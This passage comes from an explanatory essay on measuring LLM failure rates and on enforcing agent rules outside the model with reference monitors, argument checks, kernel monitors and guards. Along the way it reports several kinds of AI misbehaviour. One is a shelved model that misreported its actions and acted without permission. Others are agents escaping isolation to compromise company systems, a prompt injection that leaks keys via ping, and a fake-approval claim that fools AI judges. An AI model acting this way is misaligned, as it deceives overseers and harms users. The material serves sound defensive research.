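An instruction can look perfect in a small test. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, instructed three OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. On 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained. Without the instruction, they did so on 30% and 38% of the questions, respectively.

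Only 40 of the 50 questions called for abstaining. Even if those 40 had been a random sample, a failure rate of up to 7.2% would still be plausible after no failures. The sample was not random, because Hintsanen wrote the questions by hand to represent particular difficulties, such as two sources that contradict each other. The result is therefore an empirical assurance that does not allow an upper limit to be calculated for the failure rate on ordinary questions.

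A second test used 100 questions drawn at random from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models received no supporting text, and any answer counted as a failure, even a true one. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini again did so on every question, which puts the upper limit on their failure rate at about 3% for questions from that collection. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, was given the same instruction and answered 38 of the 100.

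The same experiment contains evidence that GPT-4o-mini's failure rate was above zero. In another condition, Hintsanen combined the instruction with a program that blocks poorly supported answers, and GPT-4o-mini still answered two of the 100 questions. Because the program can only block answers, the model itself must have answered both on this new run with the same instruction. That makes at least two failures in 200 runs. With a true failure rate of 1%, 100 runs would produce no failures 37% of the time.

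The rate at which the instruction makes models decline answerable questions is just as uncertain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten questions they could have answered from the supplied text, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%.

### The older argument about life-critical software

Engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago with flight-control software. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues' survey of safety-critical industries. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand test rigs running continuously.

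In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing can't establish rates this low. They also considered getting around the problem by having separate teams write versions of a program that then vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. But different teams can make the same mistake on the same difficult input, so independence can't be assumed, and showing that joint failures are that rare would take the same impossible amount of testing.

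Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the point in Bayesian terms in the same year. Suppose an observer starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another and then sees $n$ trials without a failure. The probability that the next $n$ trials are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

which is barely more than one half. A million clean trials would therefore give this observer about an even chance of another clean million. Anyone who is much more confident must have other evidence, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof or a record of similar systems.

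For ordinary software some of that evidence exists, because engineers can read the program and reason about each branch. They can't yet do this with a language model's weights, so claims about a model's reliability have to depend more on test results. But few deployers need a billion-to-one target. If a program can check the outputs, testing for five nines is practical, because 300,000 calls at ten per second take a little over eight hours. Testing for a billion-to-one target would take three billion calls, or more than nine years at the same speed.

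### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

A tester who knows where failures are likely can learn more from each trial. To find out where they are likely, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and replaced names and numbers with blanks. This produced nine templates, each of which gave about 100,000 questions with known answers. Three small models answered them: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each question the researchers took a majority vote over 4 to 24 runs, depending on the model and test, and counted ties as failures.

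Often, most of a model's failures on a template involved a single value. On a template that asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one of them, the model correctly calculated that there were 84 golf balls but then gave two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the number of cups of water was 1, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. Gemini repeatedly got $35 \times 43$ wrong on one template, where 81% of its failures involved the value 35.

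These failures are systematic, and nobody would have predicted them from the wording of the questions. Voting over more runs concentrated the failures further, because a majority vote removes occasional errors but keeps any error the model makes on most runs.

Kim and colleagues use this concentration to estimate failure rates with fewer trials, in two stages. The first, called the cross-entropy method, starts with questions chosen uniformly. The program notes which values appear in the failures, makes those values somewhat more likely in the next batch, and repeats this ten times. The second stage, importance sampling, draws questions from the resulting distribution $Q$ and corrects for the fact that it contains too many difficult ones. Each failure counts with the weight $P(x)/Q(x)$, where $P$ is the original distribution:

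$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The researchers also mix some of the original distribution into $Q$ to keep every kind of question in the test and prevent extreme weights.

Suppose 1% of questions contain a troublesome value, the model fails on 1% of those, and it never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A uniform sample of 100,000 questions would contain about 10 failures, which gives an estimate with a typical error of about 32%. If half the sample contains that value instead, it will contain about 500 failures. Each now counts as 0.02 of a failure, because the value is 50 times more common in this sample than in the original population. The estimate is the same on average, but its typical error falls to about 4.5%.

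The largest saving in the experiments was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the template with the value 35 and votes over 16 runs. The next-best combination of model and template saved a factor of about 17, and most saved between 1 and 10. The method saved almost nothing on a template where Gemini's failures were spread more evenly. Savings were also smaller with fewer votes, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for single answers without voting, which many deployed systems use.

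The estimates distinguish models that an ordinary test would not. On one template, with votes over 16 runs, gpt-oss-20b failed on an estimated 254 questions per million and Qwen on 614. Both exceed 99.9% accuracy, and on a test of 1,000 questions each would most likely score 100%. Even gpt-oss-20b would have to fail about 25 times less often to reach five nines.

For some combinations, a million samples contained no failures, and the paper puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 5.3 per million with 99% confidence. Taken at face value, this meets five nines on that template. However, to save computation, the researchers drew the samples from 16 to 40 stored outputs per question instead of running the model again each time. A failure too rare to appear in the stored outputs can't appear in the samples either, so the limit is less secure than if it came from a million new runs.

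A deployer would also need inputs that can be varied systematically, as the templates can. The shop could fill in blanks for product, date and delivery status, but some customer messages fit no template. The method is still useful for messages that do, and the problem values it finds may have a specific fix. For instance, if a model can't reliably take two sevenths of a number, the deployer can use ordinary software for that calculation.

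### Forecasting before the first failure

Importance sampling needs some failures to learn from. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict failures that have not yet occurred. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, written $p(x)$ earlier, which is the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a harmless answer may still have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one, which a pass-or-fail score does not record.

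With more queries, the most dangerous one in the sample tends to be more dangerous. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests, under fairly general conditions, that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then calculate $Q(n)$ for a deployment with many more queries.

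For example, suppose the test shows that the worst query in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of failing, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 10,000 should fail about 0.2% of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would very probably have seen no failures.

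The researchers tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, but the average error across all sample sizes for this task was a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave accurate forecasts.

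In another experiment, Jones and colleagues studied risk that comes from the system prompt. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions under each one. Their forecast of this probability for the worst prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. A company that lets thousands of customers write system prompts could use such a forecast, though a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent.

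The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would be too expensive. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new purposes for it.

Another weakness is that the method relies on ten queries. The rule of three needs no assumption about how risk varies between inputs, but this forecast assumes that the worst queries in the test lie on the same curve as the far worse ones outside it. A failure like gpt-oss-20b's with 2/7 may break that assumption. If the test contained no query with that fraction, its ten riskiest queries might not reveal the failure.

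### Capability has improved faster than reliability

Better models could make these problems less pressing, but gains in average accuracy have not brought equal gains in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics:

- Consistency includes the outcome consistency described earlier, and also covers whether repeated runs take similar steps and use similar resources.
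- Robustness compares accuracy under disturbance with normal accuracy. The disturbances were tool failures, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions.
- Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety combines how often an agent violates a constraint with how severe the violations are.

The overall score is the average of the first three. Across the 15 models, released over 24 months, this score rose only slightly while accuracy improved substantially. The score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general-assistant tasks.

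Agents mostly coped with failed tools and changed data formats, but many did worse with rephrased instructions. A deployer might have expected the opposite, because a broken tool makes the task harder and rephrasing leaves it unchanged.

The agents' stated confidence has become more accurate on average. But on the general-assistant tasks, it has not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some recent models it has become worse. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

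Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics and weights is subjective, that a language model judged the safety violations, and that running at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of systems that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy. The average also includes scores for handling failed tools and changed formats, which had little room to rise because most models already did well on them.

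Five runs per task is also a small sample. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task should score 0 for outcome consistency, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. The 26 customer-service tasks amount to 130 runs per model, far too few to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%. The agents in these experiments still fail often, and the results can't show how they would compare at the reliability an unattended system might need.

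### Choosing a target

A reliability target should depend on the consequences of a failure. Misfiling a support ticket once in 1,000 calls may be tolerable where making a wrong payment at the same rate isn't. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise get a good average. Their safety score follows a standard definition of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity.

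The target also depends on whether a failure can be undone. A rollback restored Lemkin's database, but an email sent to the wrong customer can't be recalled in a comparable way. A deployer can sometimes loosen the target by making an action reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for 30 days, which may be much easier than achieving another nine of reliability.

Industrial standards also set failure limits by severity. The FAA's limit of one in a billion applies to catastrophic failures, and lesser ones have looser limits. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a dangerous-failure probability below 1 in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strictest level for industrial safety systems. The underlying standard, IEC 61508, sets a band of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per demand for functions that seldom have to act, and uses hourly rates for those in constant use. A language-model deployer who borrows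 one of these figures has to specify its unit, because for an agent that makes thousands of tool calls an hour, one failure per 100,000 calls is a much looser requirement than one per 100,000 hours.

The reliability target also depends on whether a person reviews the output. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful to a programmer who reads each suggestion. If nobody reviews the output, as with a customer-service agent that issues refunds, every failure takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend stricter requirements for more autonomous agents. Review only helps if the reviewer can recognise a failure and has enough time to look for one.

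The shop can work out its own target from the harm it will accept. If it handles 2.4 million conversations a year and tolerates one disclosed address in that time, the failure rate must be below 1 in 2.4 million. Showing this takes about 7.2 million checked conversations without a disclosure, or three years of traffic. The shop can't do that before launch, and any edit to the prompt would restart the count. It would need a looser target, a less harmful kind of failure or a safeguard whose effect doesn't have to be estimated from samples.

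Model developers face similar decisions on a larger scale. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. It also sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

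Jain compares the model with its predecessor and doesn't mention a required failure rate, so we can't tell from the decision how many nines of reliability OpenAI wants. The decision does show that OpenAI treated reliability as a condition separate from capability. The two faults are also worse together. If an agent exceeds its permission and reports this truthfully, a reviewer has a chance to reverse the action, but if the report is false, the reviewer may never check.

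Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when it meets difficulty. Prompt writers face the same trade-off when telling a model to ask first leaves more tasks unfinished.

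## Rules enforced outside the model

A shop that lets its assistant pay refunds might require a manager's approval for any refund above $50. If the rule is only in the system prompt, the shop has to estimate how often the model breaks it. If a program between the model and the payment system rejects any unapproved refund above $50, the shop can examine that program instead.

Enforcement means sending every output or action through a mechanism that can stop it. In computer security, the component that permits or rejects each request is called a reference monitor, and the principle that no request may go around it is called complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies these ideas to agents, along with least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task needs. It recommends treating the model as untrusted, the way an operating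 system treats the programs it runs.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent's work as a path, the sequence of steps it takes. A prompt changes how likely each path is, while a check between the agent and its tools removes some paths. Suppose an agent, when asked for an $80 refund, pays it without approval in 10% of runs. An instruction would only lower that share, but a check that rejects unapproved payments would cut it to zero, even on requests that nobody tested and against an attacker who tries a thousand times. The agent receives an error and continues, so those runs now lead to something else, such as a request for approval or an attempt to move the money another way.

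The check has to run where the agent can't skip it. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent consults the checker of its own accord, so compliance is still voluntary when a system prompt tells an agent to call a rule-checking tool before each payment. Software that reads the logs afterwards can detect a bad refund but can't prevent it.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the prompt-only approach "Pretty Please" enforcement. She says it is popular because anyone can easily write any rule into a prompt and get the impression that it is in force. She argues that proper access control could have prevented one of her examples, a production-database deletion like Lemkin's.

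### One refund limit, four mechanisms

Software can intervene as early as decoding. A grammar defines which strings are well formed, for instance that a refund call consists of a tool name, an order number and an amount. At each step the decoder works out the set $A$ of tokens that could still lead to a well-formed string, masks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero, and rescales the rest:

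$$P'(w \mid c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{\sum_{v \in A} P(v \mid c)} \quad \text{for } w \in A.$$

No context can bring a forbidden token back.

The shop could write a grammar that allows only amounts from 0 to 50. Suppose a customer asks for an $80 refund, and the model gives the token "80" a probability of 90%, "50" a probability of 6% and "8" a probability of 4%. The grammar masks "80", so the assistant pays $50 in 60% of runs and $8 in 40%. These refunds are within the limit, but they are still wrong. A better grammar would also allow a call that refers the request to a manager, although the model might not generate it.

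A grammar constrains the form of the output but doesn't make it true. A well-formed order number can belong to another customer, and a correctly formatted reason, "arrived broken", can be false. The output can also reach its length limit halfway through a call, so the receiving program still has to reject incomplete calls. A simpler alternative is to let the model write freely and reject any output that doesn't fit the format, which leaves the attempted $80 visible as an error.

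Permissions allow or block whole classes of action. An assistant without a refund tool can't pay a refund of any size, whatever it writes. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, access control depends only on which agent is acting and what type of action it proposes, not on the amount or anything that happened before. The shop can partly get around this by splitting the tool in two. One version pays refunds, which the payment system caps at $50, and the other only places a request in the manager's queue.

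Permissions fail when a harmless-looking action can do the same thing as a forbidden one. The refund limit does little to prevent losses if the assistant can also issue gift cards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case in which Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but ran `ping`, which tests a network connection, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the address for `ping` to look up. The lookup would then carry the keys to the attacker's server.

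An argument check can implement the $50 limit directly. Before paying, the tool tests whether the amount is at most $50 or an approval for that order is on record. This check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. If it relies on an "approved" field that the model fills in, a larger payment can go through without approval.

A similar weakness appears in the checks that Hong, She and colleagues (2026) built for an airline's assistant in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Their ticket-cancelling tool compares the user's ID with the ticket owner's, but the agent supplies the user's ID as an argument. An agent that has looked up the ticket could supply the owner's ID instead, so the check stops a careless agent more reliably than a deceived one. Taking the ID from the login, as the shop's order lookup does, would close this gap.

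Three refunds of $40 on one order each pass the argument check, yet they add up to $120. To prevent this, a monitor has to keep a history. It stores the sum $s$ that each customer has received that day and allows a new refund $v$ only if $s + v \leq 50$ or a manager has approved it. If two requests arrive together, both might be checked against $s = 0$, so the monitor has to test and update the total in one indivisible step. If the shop runs separate chat and telephone assistants, they also need to share the total.

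Monitors that track the history of calls can also enforce rules about order, such as no refund before a successful login. Kaptein and colleagues' main example is an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an email outside the company. Checking each call separately can't detect the combination. The monitor usually doesn't need the full history, only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far and whether a person has approved the next step.

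All these checks rely on the agent acting only through its tools. A coding agent can write a script that performs a restricted action, and a check on tool calls then detects only that the agent ran a script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the monitor in the operating system's kernel, which handles every request to open a file, start a program or use the network. One of its rules blocks any attempt to save changes with the version-control program Git until the project's tests have passed, even if the attempt comes from inside a script. The monitor slowed agents' work by 1.9%. An agent could still get around a rule that matches Git by name if it wrote its own substitute for Git.

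A guarantee by construction also depends on the monitor working correctly even when the agent tries to get around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How many rules a program can check

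To see how many rules such checks could enforce, Hong and colleagues examined the rules from two benchmarks, one for airline customer service and one for an in-car voice assistant. They also included a policy that language models had generated for a medical-records assistant. After removing sentences that required nothing of the agent, they judged that ordinary code could enforce 42 of 51 airline rules, 17 of 18 car rules and 34 of 57 medical rules, or 74% in total.

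Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 needed only simple measures: argument checks, format checks, a fixed confirmation dialogue or fixed reply text. The other five required monitoring the history or tracking where information goes. That share may be low because of the applications chosen. Zheng and colleagues found that 16% of the rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects depended on several events.

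The rules that Hong and colleagues could not enforce covered areas such as tone, made-up information, following a procedure and common sense. For example, the airline's assistant must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and enforcing that rule requires judging what counts as asking. A programmer can enforce some of these rules by changing the system. If the assistant must collect the customer's details before the trip details, separate agents can handle the two stages.

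Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks, keeping the full policy in the system prompt both times. The table shows the share of runs that broke an enforceable rule without the checks, and the share of tasks completed on the first attempt.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
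| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place, the violation rate is zero, but this follows from the design rather than from measurement, because the same code that defines a violation also blocks it. If a check contained a mistake, the forbidden calls it let through would not count as violations. The rate also excludes rules that have no check. In the medical test, these include ten that needed a medical expert's knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

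The increase in completed tasks is more surprising, because people often expect restrictions to make agents less useful. It was statistically significant for the car and medical tests but not for the airline test, where GPT-4o's gain of 12 points amounts to six tasks. Hong and colleagues read the records of the runs and suggest that the error messages helped. A blocked agent learns which rule it broke and can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. Some customers in the airline test ask for things they aren't entitled to, so blocking a forbidden action may itself turn a failed task into a successful one.

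In the medical test, narrower tools reduced violations even before any checks were added. GPT-5 broke a rule in 39% of runs with two general tools for sending web requests, and in 23% with eight tools for specific operations. When simulated users tried to provoke violations, the rates rose to 78% with the general tools and 62% with the specific ones, so the checks were still needed.

### Irreversible actions and fallible judges

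Some rules are beyond any check of this kind, however well engineers build it. Shawn Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a gate that decides before each action whether to allow it, block it or substitute another. An ideal gate never lets a forbidden sequence of actions happen and never interferes with a permitted one. Ray proves that such a gate exists if and only if two conditions hold:

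- Every violation becomes definite after finitely many actions, so that nothing later can repair it.
- The gate's memory is sufficient to recognise that point.

The proof assumes that the gate receives correct answers about every fact in the rule.

The limit on total daily refunds meets both conditions because one identifiable payment breaks it. The rule "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email" fails the first condition because the email could always still arrive, so no moment counts as the violation. The gate can't force an email to follow a refund it allows, and blocking the refund may stop a sequence that would have complied. The shop can avoid the problem by requiring the email before the refund or, while the payment is still reversible, by holding it until the email has gone out.

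The assumption about correct facts is harder to satisfy. If the shop pays refunds only for items that arrived damaged, no database field contains the answer, so a person or a model has to judge the customer's message. Either will sometimes miss a violation and sometimes block a legitimate refund. For any fixed evidence, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses, a classical result in statistics. More judges reading the same message can't improve on that limit, but new evidence, such as a photograph of the item, may lower it.

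A judge's misses accumulate over a long task, just as failures per step do. If 1% of an agent's proposed actions are violations and the judge misses 5% of those, the chance that at least one violation gets through in 100 independent actions is 4.9%. The system therefore has a failure rate again, even if the code around the judge is deterministic.

An attacker can also influence what the judge reads. Ray took descriptions of forbidden requests and added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the request. For 8 of 11 models acting as judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The requests were unchanged, so a check that looked up approvals in a database would have given the same verdict with or without the claim.

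In another of Ray's experiments, a gate built on a small language model cut successful attacks on an agent from 4.7% to 0.4% of 949 runs by blocking 78% of the agent's calls. Completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. Among 389 tasks run both with and without the gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so we can't predict how the whole system will behave by testing the gate on a fixed list of calls.

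Ray also considers whether software can analyse a set of rules in advance, for example to find out whether a rule can ever block anything. If each total only goes up and the rules compare it with fixed numbers, as in the refund limit, an algorithm can always answer this question, though it may take a long time. If the rules may use two counters that can also go down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can answer it for every set of rules. The monitor can still enforce such rules one action at a time, but no general tool can reliably find the rules that never block anything.

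### Judging a text and watching an action

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a program an exact guard if it inspects a model's output, blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted. They prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm gives the right verdict on every string in finite time. The theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string.

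If the policy is decidable, its algorithm can serve as the guard. The other direction takes three steps:

1. Suppose an exact guard exists, and someone wants to know whether a certain string is forbidden.
2. They try prompts and sequences of random choices one after another until the model produces that string. Since every string is possible, this search eventually ends.
3. They run the guard on the result. Its verdict is correct, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

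Therefore, no guard can enforce an undecidable policy exactly. Any guard for such a policy makes infinitely many errors, and one that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A program can always check whether text contains a listed phrase, but no program can determine for every script whether running it would refund more than $50. A script could carry out any computation and then refund $80, so predicting the refund would require determining whether the computation finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all computations. A monitor on the payment system avoids this problem by letting the script run and rejecting any refund over $50 that it requests. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that observes every action and can stop it enforces any ban on a listed set of actions exactly. This is a strong reason to check an agent's actions rather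 than the code it writes.

The theorem has less bearing on practice than the title suggests. Real models stop at a length limit, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and an enormous table of verdicts could in principle serve as an exact guard. The paper also proves that a guard can make infinitely many errors and still err extremely rarely. For any distribution of outputs and any small number $\delta$, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks a permitted output with probability below $\delta$. The theorem therefore sets no minimum failure rate, although it rules out a general method for building perfect guards.

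Monitoring actions helps only if the monitor can recognise the harmful action. When the assistant sends a customer a message, the action is always the same and the harm depends on the words. The monitor then has to judge the text, so it has the same difficulties as a guard.

### From a sentence to a specification

A manager would write the refund limit as "refunds above $50 need approval," which doesn't specify whether the limit applies per item, per order or per customer, or whether it includes shipping costs and store credit. A programmer has to decide each of these details, and the monitor will then enforce those decisions perfectly even if the manager meant something else.

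Many policies are vaguer than this one. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% had no stated requirements. Another 24% had only goals, such as declining to answer questions about private information, with "private" left undefined. Only seven benchmarks had rules precise enough to check. In a benchmark on customer records, no single rule can fit two of the cases. The agent had to refuse to say whether a potential customer counted as qualified "considering recent discussions", but had to answer almost the same question when the wording was "after assessing recent discussions".

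Zheng and colleagues found that 83% of 1,361 rules in software projects' instruction files concerned something a computer can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file, but only 26% of those included everything needed to write a check. "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests, and "do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has said in the current session. Rules about several events lacked such details most often, in 95% of cases. A language model classified the rules, and people confirmed its labels on a sample of 100 statements.

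Zheng and colleagues have the agent fill in the details, since it has read the project. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules that an agent had written beforehand prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. The kernel applies each rule the same way every time, so the remaining quarter presumably involved rules that were missing or wrong, or behaviour that the kernel can't observe. Only rules loaded before the agent starts provide a guarantee, because an agent that an attacker has deceived can write itself weak rules during the task, although it can't loosen the earlier ones.

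Models do not yet reliably translate ordinary language into formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25–34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A translation can be valid in form but wrong in meaning, so a checker may accept it and run without revealing the error. The researchers rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

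Even so, an error in translating a rule into code is easier to deal with than a model that doesn't follow the rule. Someone translates the rule once, and other people can read and test the code before it takes effect. The shop's staff could write down twenty refunds with the verdict they expect for each, including one of exactly $50, two of $30 to the same customer and one in store credit. If the code gives the expected verdict on all twenty, it will still do so after the model or prompt changes.

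A specification can also be exact and too strict. Hong and colleagues suggest that a programmer could enforce the airline's compensation rule by blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". A passenger who writes "I'd like my money back" would get nothing. The shop's daily limit has a milder version of the same fault, because a customer who returns three $30 items has to wait for a manager.

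For this reason, Dantas and colleagues measure enforcement by the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without a violation, so a gate that blocks everything scores zero. They report a study of agents handling transactions. Even when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax.

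That result seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' finding that checks did no harm and sometimes helped. Both studies used tests from the same family, so the subject matter probably doesn't explain the difference. Hong and colleagues covered every enforceable rule in the airline test and gave the agent a reason for each refusal, which leaves fewer unsafe actions available and makes the safe ones easier to find. No one has independently replicated either result, so a deployer would have to measure how many tasks the agent completes with the checks on.

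### Why partial enforcement can be enough

Enforcing 74% of the rules leaves 26% to the model, and breaking just one of those could cause a disaster. The risk is smaller than that share suggests, because rules differ greatly in importance. Much of the worst damage comes from paying money, deleting data and changing access rights, and these actions usually go through a tool with exact arguments that a program can check. No program can enforce rules about tone, but breaking them rarely causes serious harm.

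Suppose the shop adds a limit of $2,000 a day on all refunds paid without approval. If the code is right and no other tool pays out money, the shop can lose at most $2,000 a day through these refunds, even if an attacker controls every word the assistant writes. The shop can state this limit without knowing how often the model fails, and it doesn't need to run new tests when it edits the prompt. The model may still grant many small refunds it shouldn't, up to the daily limit.

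Rules enforced outside the model offer less protection when the harm comes from what the model says. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. A false statement to a customer involves no tool call with an amount to check, and they found that no program could rule out made-up information. A company can limit the assistant to fixed replies on such subjects, but that removes much of the reason for using a language model.

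Amer and colleagues also object that blocking can itself cause harm, for instance by withholding a warning or a remedy. How serious this is depends on what happens to a blocked request. A blocked $80 refund goes to a manager, and the customer waits a day. If a medical assistant can't order an urgent drug because the patient's authorisation is missing from the record, a day's wait may do more harm than breaking the rule would have. Before making such a rule absolute, the hospital needs someone who can respond quickly and has the authority to override it.

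## Statistical bounds on a prompt's failure rate

No program can check whether everything the shop's assistant tells customers is true, so the shop still depends on the model and its prompt for truthfulness. A prompt can't rule out false statements, but the shop can put a statistical bound on how often a given prompt leads to them, which is the nearest thing to a guarantee about the prompt itself.

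### From a test result to an upper limit

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 customer questions at random, runs the assistant on each and finds 20 false answers. The observed failure rate $\hat F$ is 2%, but another 1,000 questions might have produced 15 false answers, or 28. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed average is likely to fall below the true one. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$F \leq \hat F + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

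For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the square root is 3.9%, so the shop can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5.9%.

That limit is loose because the inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, so it allows for as much chance variation as a 50% failure rate would produce, and the number of failures varies much less when failures are rare. If each answer either passes or fails, the shop can use the binomial distribution to find the highest failure rate at which 20 or fewer failures would occur in at least 5% of samples. This rate, called the exact or Clopper-Pearson bound, is about 2.9%.

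Unlike a percentage alone, a bound accounts for the size of the test. One failure in 50 questions is a rate of 2%, but the exact upper bound is 9.1%.

### Why choosing among prompts costs confidence

The shop has probably written several prompts and wants to use the best one. Suppose it tests 20 prompts that all have a true failure rate of 3%. A typical prompt then fails on about 30 of the 1,000 questions, but some do better by luck. If the results are independent, the luckiest prompt will show about 20 failures. Its exact bound is 2.9%, below the true rate of 3%. Each bound had at most a 5% chance of being too low, but by taking the best score, the shop picked the prompt whose bound was most likely to be too low.

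The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which allows the bound for each of $N$ prompts an error probability of $\delta/N$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so all the bounds hold together with the stated confidence, even if the prompts tend to fail on the same questions. With 20 prompts and $\delta$ = 5%, each bound is allowed an error probability of 0.25%. For a prompt with 20 failures, the Hoeffding bound rises from 5.9% to about 7.5%, and the exact bound from 2.9% to about 3.6%. Adding more prompts raises the Hoeffding bound slowly, to 9.0% with 1,000 prompts, because $N$ enters the formula only through a logarithm.

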